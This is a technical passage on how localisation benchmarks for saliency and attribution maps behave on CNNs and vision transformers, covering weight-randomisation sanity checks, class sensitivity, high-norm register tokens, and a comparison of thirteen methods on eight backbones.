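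Blurring doesn't help every method on every network. It improved Integrated Gradients on ResNet18 as well, but it didn't consistently improve Input x Gradient there or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, which centres a layer's values around zero. Rao and colleagues argue that this centring effectively randomises the signs of the contributions, so adding up neighbouring values no longer recovers the evidence.

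The justification given for blurring is that in a piecewise linear network, the Input x Gradient values add up to the logit, apart from bias terms. If each unit responds mainly to a limited area, a local sum is a reasonable summary of that area's contribution. This argument is weaker for a ViT, where attention connects all the patches from the first layer on. Summing within each patch would at least match how the ViT divides the image.

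The pointing game can be much less sensitive to blurring than the insertion test, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the class score. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred maps for ResNet-50, the pointing-game score against ImageNet boxes went from 81.7% to 82.1% for Integrated Gradients and from 89.5% to 89.0% for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's insertion score improved from 0.387 to 0.565.

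By contrast, averaging over 16 x 16-pixel cells raised SmoothGrad's pointing game score on ResNet-50 from 78.9% to 91.9% in *Playing the Network Backward*. That test used masks, which a slightly misplaced peak is more likely to miss than a box, and a cell seems to count as a hit if it touches any part of the object. Both differences could make smoothing look more helpful than it did against boxes.

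### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network. Input x Gradient usually goes back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because explaining a few layers is easier and late features tend to localise better. They therefore ran each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For the middle and last layers, they treated everything before the chosen layer as preprocessing and explained the rest.

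Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored near chance on GridPG at the input pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did poorly except near the end of the network, while the main LRP version did well throughout. These results held across seven convolutional networks. Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead over gradient methods on GridPG therefore comes from the layer at which people apply it.

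Some of this agreement is guaranteed by the formulas. Let x_ik be feature k at position i, g_ik the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature, and N the number of positions. The two maps are

Grad-CAM_i = max(0, Σ_k x_ik · (1/N) Σ_j g_jk)

Input x Gradient_i = Σ_k x_ik g_ik

In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, so every position has the same gradient. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and the two maps are identical once negative values are removed. Standard VGG19 has no global average pooling, so the similar scores there are more informative.

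The same identity holds for a ViT that averages its final patch tokens. In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the final patch tokens receive no gradient, so both formulas give a blank map there. Comparing methods "at the same layer" as Grad-CAM would therefore mean applying them to the tokens that enter the last layer's attention. Nishankar and colleagues use these tokens, which are also the standard choice in a popular Grad-CAM library.

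Input x Gradient and Grad-CAM can disagree at this point, because from here a patch can affect the class score only through the class token's attention to it. With a single attention head, and ignoring the patch's effect on the attention weights themselves, the patch's gradient is proportional to the attention it receives from the class token. Input x Gradient uses each patch's own gradient, while Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches, so a patch that receives almost no attention from the class token can still get a high Grad-CAM value.

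Nishankar and colleagues compared attribution methods at different layers. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM placed 56% of its energy inside the masks, while Input x Gradient, computed at the pixels, placed 31%. Grad-CAM only had to trace the output back through the classification head and the last of 12 layers, so an unknown part of the gap is due to this difference in depth. Applying Input x Gradient to the tokens Grad-CAM used would show how much.

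Depth can't explain every difference, though. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ used the same tokens in this benchmark and differ only in how they weight the features. But the Grad-CAM++ peak fell inside the box on 49% of the images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM and 61% for a random point.

A same-layer comparison also leaves out several methods made for transformers. Rollout, Chefer-LRP and LeGrad combine attention matrices from many layers, so they have no single starting layer to match. Restricting them to the last layer would test different methods from the ones people use.

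## Whether the score depends on the class and on the trained weights

A map that outlines the most conspicuous object in a photograph can get a high localisation score without explaining the network's decision. Experimenters can check for this by computing the map again for a different class, or after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, its localisation score is weak evidence that it explains the decision.

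### Changing the class

Raw attention and attention rollout produce the same map for an image whether the class being explained is "dog" or "sofa". Both methods use only the attention matrices, which the network computes before the classification head turns the class token into logits, so choosing a different logit to explain doesn't change the map.

LRP starts from the chosen logit, but Chefer and colleagues found that the versions they tested gave roughly the same map for every class. One likely reason is that the class determines only where the relevance starts. Each unit then divides the relevance it receives in proportions that depend on the image but not on the class, and these versions keep only the positive shares.

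Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the first unit one layer down receives 70% of it, compared with 40% if it all starts in the second. After three layers, these shares are 58% and 56%, so the starting point hardly matters. This can't be the whole explanation, because partial LRP also barely responded to the class, even though it stops at the last attention matrix. Chefer-LRP uses the gradient of the class score at every layer, so the class keeps affecting the map.

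Chefer and colleagues measured the effect with their perturbation tests on the ImageNet validation set. They blanked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and computed the area under the accuracy curve, first with maps for the predicted class and then with maps for the annotated class. These are the results in percent, with the predicted class before the arrow:

| Method | Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) |
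|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 → 42.02 | 34.06 → 33.56 |
| LRP | 43.49 → 43.49 | 41.94 → 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 → 50.49 | 19.64 → 19.64 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.16 → 55.04 | 17.03 → 16.04 |

A class-specific method should do better when its map is computed for the annotated class, since the test measures accuracy on that class. Grad-CAM and Chefer-LRP improve, while LRP scores 43.49% either way. Rollout and raw attention have one score each because their maps are the same for every class.

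The gains are small partly because the predicted and annotated classes differ only when the network is wrong, so the two maps are identical on all other images. If the network misclassified a fifth of the images, Chefer-LRP's gain of 0.88 points would amount to 4.4 points on those images. Many mistakes are also between similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, for which a faithful method may rightly give similar maps.

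The fault is easier to see in photographs with two objects of different classes. Chefer and colleagues show examples in which only Grad-CAM and Chefer-LRP produce different maps for the two classes, though they call Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing. These are a few selected pictures, not a scored test. Still, rollout beat Grad-CAM by more than 14 points of mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation, even though Grad-CAM's maps depend on the class and rollout's don't.

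### Why the images need several objects

A benchmark with one annotated object per image compares one map with one region. Two methods that produce the same map therefore get the same score, even if only one of them would have produced a different map for another class.

A class-agnostic map has a limited score when an image contains several objects of different classes. Suppose there are k such objects, none of them overlap, and the experimenter explains each class in turn. The map's energy scores then average at most 1/k, as on a grid. Its highest point can hit only one object, so its average pointing-game score is also at most 1/k. If the map exactly covers two objects of equal size, its IoU with each is 0.5.

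GridPG artificially combines several classes in one image, and on this test LeGrad distinguished the target class on DINO at close to chance level. Photographs that naturally contain several classes, such as those in the pointing game's "difficult" subset, don't have the unusual appearance of a grid.

*Playing the Network Backward* tests attribution methods on PASCAL VOC 2012 by explaining each annotated class in a photograph separately and comparing the result with that class's mask. Across 2,743 image-class pairs, the tuned version of its Routing Game placed 45.9% of its energy in the correct mask, compared with 41.3% for Chefer-LRP, the best existing method. On ImageNet-S, the two methods scored 71.1% and 61.5%. The lower scores on VOC could come from confusion between classes, but smaller objects would also lower them. Many VOC photographs have only one annotated class, and a class-agnostic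 map loses nothing on those. Separate scores for images with two or more classes would make the test more informative.

Experimenters could also score the change itself. In this example, a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the numbers are percentages of each map's energy:

| Map | On the dog | On the cat | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific method, "dog" | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Class-specific method, "cat" | 20 | 50 | 30 |
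| Class-agnostic method, either class | 45 | 35 | 20 |

The ordinary energy score averages 55% for the class-specific method and 40% for the class-agnostic one. A difference score takes the share of the "dog" map's energy that falls on the dog and subtracts the share of the "cat" map's energy that falls there. The class-specific method gets 60 − 20 = 40 points, and the class-agnostic method gets zero. The subtraction also removes any advantage from large or central objects, since both maps are scored on the same region. It works less well when the classes are similar, or when the second class isn't in the picture, because the correct location for its map is then unknown.

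### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether maps depend on what the network has learned. Their main test, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Give the layer nearest the output new random weights and compute the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until all the weights are random.
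4. Compare each new map with the original.

If the map stays the same throughout, it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing doesn't show that a map is correct, since random noise would also pass by changing every time.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network. They also ran it on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

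For Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also computed the rank correlation with the original map, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. It stayed well above zero when they used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the image, so a pixel with a value of zero gets no attribution whatever the weights are, and bright areas can keep large values while their signs change at random.

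Many localisation benchmarks take absolute values before scoring, which discards the signs, the part of the map that responded to the weights. Integrated Gradients could therefore pass the randomisation test with signed values and still get similar localisation scores for a random network and a trained one.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

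### The dispute over map similarity

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree that explanations should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradient methods on this randomisation test but better on a faithfulness test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring parts of an image with blurred copies and tracked the network's output.

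Part of the problem is the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two maps, A and B:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero, so the second factor and SSIM are both close to zero. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect result on the test. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may explain some of their success. Rank correlation has the same weakness, because two independent noise maps have a correlation of about zero.

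Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomised. The random layers can only use what the trained lower layers pass on, so they can't respond to a patch of grass if the lower layers don't. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights centred on zero receives two groups with the same number of activations, but the activations in one group are ten times as large. By one of their theorems, when the large activations' total contribution is positive, the small activations' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

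Residual connections preserve still more. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were clearly correlated. The explanation also hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output hadn't changed much. Their experiments used convolutional networks, but the same argument probably applies to ViTs, which also have residual connections.

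They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring changes only where the network responds to the image, or leaving out what passes through the residual connections. They concede that both refinements are hard to define for networks in general, and that their faithfulness test, like other perturbation tests, relies on unusual images.

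Other choices also affect the test's result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on Inception fell close to zero after randomising only the last layer, and notes that results depend on how the new weights are drawn. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a transformer image classifier. It reports low similarity overall, but higher values for Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the attributions, than for rank correlation.

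### Random weights on ViT-B/16

*Playing the Network Backward* applied cascading randomisation to ViT-B/16 using 565 ImageNet-S images. The table below shows how similar the trained network's maps are to those from the end of the cascade, along with the trained network's localisation scores. Rank correlation uses absolute values, and HOG correlation compares edge directions in the two maps.

| Method | Energy in the mask (%) | Rank correlation | HOG correlation |
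|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, tuned | 71.1 | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| LRP-γ | 64.4 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| AttnLRP | 64.4 | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| Chefer-LRP | 61.5 | −0.175 | 0.150 |
| KernelSHAP | 56.5 | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| CheferCAM | 53.3 | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| SmoothGrad | 51.7 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Routing Game, basic | 50.9 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 41.1 | −0.003 | 0.041 |

The basic Routing Game, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, keeps a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods. The tuned version keeps 0.450 and has the best localisation score. LRP-γ also localises well, but its rank correlation is close to zero, so a method can have a high localisation score with either a relatively high rank correlation or almost none.

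KernelSHAP's HOG correlation of 0.867 comes from its image segments, which follow the edges in the photograph regardless of the network. Rollout keeps a rank correlation of only 0.120, so it responds to the weights even though it can't respond to the class. Chefer-LRP's negative value means that the two maps are still related, but tend to order the pixels in opposite ways.

The randomisation left the trained weights in place in the layer that produces the queries, keys and values, as well as in the normalisation layers, position codes and class token. Some of the remaining similarity may come from these parts, and randomising them too would show how much.

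According to the paper, the calculation behind the map changed even though the map didn't change much. The paper treats attribution as a distribution over paths from the class score back to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the trained and randomised networks rose to about the level found between two separately randomised networks, which is 0.96 for the Routing Game. Adding up the paths that end at each pixel then hides this difference.

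The paper nevertheless accepts that the map fails the test and isn't adequate for debugging a model. That seems right, because users see the map, not the paths. The large path distance is also weak evidence for the method, because the paper's theorems imply, under certain assumptions, that path distributions will diverge as more layers become random.

### Maps that ignore the network

A rank correlation of 0.45 doesn't measure how well the randomised map would localise. The two maps might agree mainly about the background, or both might outline the object. To find out, experimenters would have to score the randomised map against the mask, along with other maps that contain no information about the trained network.

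Adebayo and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and needs no training. They found the resemblance striking, but they didn't score the edge maps on localisation. The segmentation comparison by Chefer and colleagues and the main ViT-B/16 comparison in *Playing the Network Backward* don't include any map that ignores the network. A fuller test would add four:

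- **A central blob.** This map falls off smoothly from the middle of the image as a Gaussian, and extends the centre-point baseline to scores that use the whole map. On a centred square object that covers a quarter of a 224 x 224 image, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 56 pixels has an energy score of 0.51. With 28 pixels, the score is 0.91. The experimenter should choose the width on separate images.
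- **An edge map.** Photographs often have a sharp subject and a blurred background, so edges may collect on the object. Averaging the edge map over 16 x 16-pixel patches would make it comparable to patch-level methods.
- **A general saliency predictor.** This is a separate model that predicts where people look in a picture. It doesn't know which class the ViT chose, but it may be very good at finding the main object.
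- **An untrained ViT.** The experimenter runs each attribution method on networks with entirely random weights and averages the scores over several random draws. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, the standard untrained ViT in the torchvision library has a classification head of zeros. Gradient maps would then be blank, so the head needs random weights as well.

All the maps would need the same images and target regions, the same method of enlargement and the same treatment of negative values. The useful result for each method is then how much higher it scores, image by image, than the best map that ignores the network. For the comparison with the untrained ViT, it is how much higher the method scores with trained weights than with random ones.

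If the saliency predictor scored as well as AttnLRP, the benchmark could not show whether AttnLRP's maps do not depend on the network or correctly reflect a classifier that relies on the object. Repeating the comparison on photographs with several annotated classes could separate these cases, because the saliency predictor would give the same map for every class.

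## How transformer design and training shift the scores

Localisation scores assume that attribution on a patch refers to that part of the image. This assumption can fail in a vision transformer, because the token at that position may carry information from elsewhere in the image. How badly it fails depends on the network's design and training, so one attribution method can get very different scores on two networks that classify equally well.

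### Tokens that drift from their patches

In a convolutional network, each unit combines a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so the image area that influences a unit grows gradually with depth, and the centre of that area usually has the most influence. A ViT token can draw on every other token from the first layer. If a background token takes 5% of its content from the object in each of 11 layers, 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43% of its content comes from the object by the end. A method that marks this patch because of that content puts the attribution on the background, although the evidence came from the object.

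In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing in CLIP-L/14, a large ViT trained to match images with captions. In the early layers, tokens on an object attended more and more to the rest of that object. After the middle layers, they attended less to the object and more to the background. Their attribution method, CAAP, therefore avoids the late layers. It takes a patch's activations from the first two thirds of the layers, inserts them into a run on a blank image, and uses the resulting class score as the patch's attribution. Inserting a single token gave the worst results, and including its neighbours helped, so one token often seems to hold too little of the evidence.

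Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each final patch token with the class token, which summarises the image, and recorded whether the most similar patch lay inside the ImageNet bounding box. For networks trained with labels, the most similar patch was inside the box in 68.4% of images for a ResNet (using the average of its final features as the summary) but only 42.7% for a ViT. This test examines the network's features, so it doesn't explain any particular class score.

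Shi and colleagues then hid patches in the input of a ViT-B/16. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Hiding the least similar 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%. The tokens most similar to the class token therefore mostly come from patches whose pixels the network doesn't need. They conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training.

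Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT raised the share of hits from 50.1% to 59.8%, which supports their account. But accuracy also fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the comparison is between models that also differ in how well they classify. With windows in only four layers, the share rose by two percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points.

### High-norm tokens in the background

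Some background tokens seem to stop describing their patch almost entirely. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them by measuring the norm, or length, of the final token vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens stood out from about layer 15 of 40. They usually sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, and were more common near the image border than in the middle.

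To see what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on one token at a time:

| Test | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (reconstruction error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Type of aircraft in the image (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet class of the image (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 |

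"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that the network finds patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A classifier given one of these tokens is only slightly more accurate on ImageNet than one given an ordinary patch token, but the larger gap on aircraft images is hard to explain otherwise.

The class token attends strongly to these tokens, so they show up as bright spots in attention maps. The damage depends on the score. Suppose the class token spreads 45% of its attention evenly over an object of 40 patches, gives 10% to each of three high-norm background tokens, and spreads the remaining 25% over the other 153 patches. The last column shows the scores if the three tokens got no more attention than the rest of the background:

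| Score | With the bright spots | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Energy on the object | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| mIoU, threshold at the mean | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| IoU of the object, threshold at half the maximum | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Three outlier patches in the background, out of 196, are enough to fail the pointing game and ruin a segmentation that uses a fixed fraction of the maximum as its threshold. They barely affect the mean threshold in the ImageNet-Segmentation protocol. This may be one reason attention rollout can score reasonably well on that benchmark and poorly in the pointing game.

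Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on more networks and also found them in small ones, including DeiT III Small and the Base-size OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. ViTs of the size common in attribution research can therefore have high-norm tokens too. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the attention map of DINOv2 Large had a dominant bright spot where the token's norm was ordinary, so checking the norms isn't enough to rule out such spots.

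Their other tests support the storage explanation less clearly. On OpenCLIP Base, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary ones for classifying the image (69.5% against 59.2%), as expected. But they were also slightly better for predicting the exact position of their patch (8.2% against 6.8%), although the wrong guesses were further off. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2% of norms in each network as outliers, so they would find outliers even in a network without unusual tokens.

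On PVT-v2-B2, which progressively merges patches into a final 7 x 7 grid, the position of the outliers could be predicted from them 100% of the time, and they were worse for classification. The top 2% of 49 tokens is about one per image, so the 100% figure would follow if the outlier was always in the same place. High-norm tokens in such networks may have a different function.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outlier tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward step of layer 6, which were consistently very active at the outlier positions. By copying these activations to other positions and setting them to zero elsewhere, they could move the outliers to any patch, or arrange them in the shape of a heart, and the class token's attention followed. The brightest point of an attention map can therefore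 reflect where the network stored information.

### What registers fix

Darcet and colleagues remedy this by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no image patch and that the network discards at the output. The high norms then move to the registers, and the bright spots disappear from the attention maps. One register was enough, though they generally used four.

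Their object-discovery tests show how much a localisation result can change while classification stays the same. They used LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a network's features without labels, and measured the share of VOC 2007 images in which it located an object correctly:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers (%) | Objects located, without → with registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
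| DeiT III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Attention-based maps depend on the same tokens as LOST, which isn't itself an attribution method. OpenCLIP didn't benefit, apparently because LOST used its attention values as features, and these were already free of the outliers.

Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining by moving the outliers into one added token. Object discovery on DINOv2 improved by about 20 points, and the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 stayed at 71.3%. When they set the responsible activations to zero instead, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%. The network relies on the information stored in the outliers, but that information can be held in the added token instead of a background patch.

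This matters for gradient-based methods whose maps leave out the spots. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, shows examples in which raw attention marks empty background while its own gradient-based maps stay on the subject. The paper infers that the background tokens don't drive the output for words such as "cat". Given the loss of accuracy that Jiang and colleagues found, a clean map is weak evidence for this inference. Leaving the background pixels unmarked may still be correct if the information stored in those tokens came from elsewhere.

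Registers can also make an attention map cleaner but less informative. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let the class token attend only to patches, or only to registers, in the last layer, and compared the result with its normal output. In the Small and Base versions, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the Large and giant versions they didn't, and in the giant version the registers came closer. For one example image with a tidy attention map, the contribution from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the map described a part of the calculation that had little to do with the result.

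Lappe and Giese found that large models without registers have a similar problem, because the class token's residual connection carries information from earlier layers past the last attention step. Their objection applies mainly to maps of last-layer attention. A method that works back through all the layers, such as AttnLRP, can in principle trace information in a register back to the patches it came from.

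Registers don't solve the wider problem of mixing either. In the test by Shi and colleagues, adding registers removed the high norms but slightly lowered the share of hits, from 42.7% to 41.5% for the ViT trained with labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP.

### Grid patterns in pixel-level maps

Methods that compute a value for every pixel have a different problem. The ViT turns each patch into a token by multiplying its pixels p by a matrix E, which is the same for all patches. If g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the token, the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels is

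∂s/∂p = Eᵀg

If the patch embedding E gives more weight to some pixel positions within a patch, those positions tend to get larger gradients in every patch, which produces a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. The gradient g can also change abruptly from one patch to the next, which leaves visible borders. Wróbel and colleagues describe such grid patterns as stable across images and attribute them to both the patch embedding and attention. Patch-level maps have only one value per patch, so they don't show the pattern within patches.

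A regular grid over the whole image acts much like a constant background, so it pulls the energy score towards the chance floor. The peak may also land wherever the pattern is strongest.

DAVE suppresses the grid by averaging the attribution maps from 50 slightly rotated copies of the image. It first rotates each map back, so the object lines up across the maps. The grid stays fixed to the patches when the image is rotated, so rotating the maps back leaves it at a different angle in each one, and averaging blurs it.

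### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

The benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026 shows how far scores move between architectures. It applied 13 attribution methods to the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images on eight backbones:

- ResNet-50, a convolutional network
- ViT-B/16
- Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows and shifts them between layers
- PVT-v2-B2, which shrinks the sets of keys and values to save computation
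- MaxViT-S, which alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid over the whole image
- MobileViT-v2, a mixture of convolution and attention
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2, which replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear form

Only ViT-B/16 has a class token, and the benchmark applied rollout and AttnLRP only to that model. The first table covers the six methods that have two localisation scores. It lists the pointing game score against boxes first, then the energy pointing game score against masks. Saliency is the plain gradient.

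| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
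| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
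The other methods have box scores only. One of them, GradientSHAP, is a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values.

| Backbone | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Occlusion | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
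| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

On ViT-B/16, attention rollout scored 0.64 and AttnLRP 0.83.

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so chance level is 0.59, and several methods barely exceed it on ViT-B/16. Five scores reach 1.00, and eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart. When masks replace the boxes, chance level drops to 0.18 and no method scores above 0.60. Grad-CAM's lead also shrinks, with VarGrad matching or beating it on five of the eight backbones.

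Nishankar and colleagues present this as a correction of the box score, and prefer the mask results. But the box score uses the map's peak, while the mask score uses its total energy, so the change in score doesn't come only from replacing boxes with masks. A method's maps can peak on the object in every image and still put half their energy elsewhere. Scoring the peak against the masks as well would show how much of the drop comes from replacing boxes with masks.

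Comparing the box and mask scores also separates two kinds of failure. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM falls below the floor on boxes and scores only 0.27 on masks, so both its peak and its total attribution are badly placed. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ is also below the floor on boxes, at 0.49, but its mask score of 0.44 is higher than SmoothGrad's or VarGrad's, so its peak is badly placed even though most of its attribution goes to reasonable places.

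### Explanations for the failures

The benchmark offers a mechanism for each of its most striking results, with varying amounts of evidence:

| Result | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT | Linear attention spreads information over all locations, so the final features are too even | Measured on 20 images: the features vary about half as much across locations as Swin-B's (0.29 against 0.56). Nobody tested whether this causes the failure |
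| Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16 | Its weights are ratios of higher-order derivatives, and global attention can bring the denominator close to zero | Measured indirectly, through the instability of the maps |
| VarGrad is unstable on Swin-B | Added noise has abrupt effects at the borders of attention windows | None; offered as a hypothesis |
| Grad-CAM maps look blocky on Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S | Enlarging a 7 x 7 grid by a factor of 32 | The block edges match the grid cells, including on networks without shifted windows |

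The evidence on Grad-CAM++ comes from a rerun on 100 images, which measured how much the maps changed when the image changed slightly. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable, with a median change of 0.18. On ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and the least stable Grad-CAM++ map changed by 523. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but measuring the denominators directly would give better evidence.

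On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave a constant map for 78 of the 100 images. If that also happened in the main run and Quantus applied its usual tie rule, every constant map counted as a hit. Constant maps could then account for nearly all of the method's score of 0.80.

### How far the rankings transfer

The methods' box-score rankings have a mean rank correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of backbones (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give 1, and randomly shuffled ones would average 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 the correlation is 0.17, so a method's rank on a convolutional network is a poor guide to its rank on a transformer.

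Some of this disagreement must be noise, since many methods are nearly tied close to the maximum score. Splitting the images in half, ranking the methods on each half with the same backbone, and correlating the two rankings would show how high a correlation to expect given this noise.

Nishankar and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each backbone and asks whether some rank consistently higher than others. They do on the box score (χ² = 34.6, corrected p = 0.0007). This isn't separate evidence from the rank correlation, because with k methods and N backbones the two are linked:

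mean correlation = (χ²/(k − 1) − 1) / (N − 1) = (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35

A follow-up test, the Nemenyi test, says which methods differ. Two methods are distinguishable only if their average ranks differ by more than the critical difference:

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) = 3.22 × √(132/48) = 5.34

The critical difference is about half of the rank scale from 1 to 11. SmoothGrad has the best average rank, 2.94, but the test separates it only from Saliency and Input x Gradient, not from Grad-CAM, LIME or any other method. Testing four times as many backbones would halve the critical difference. The preferred mask score has no such test.

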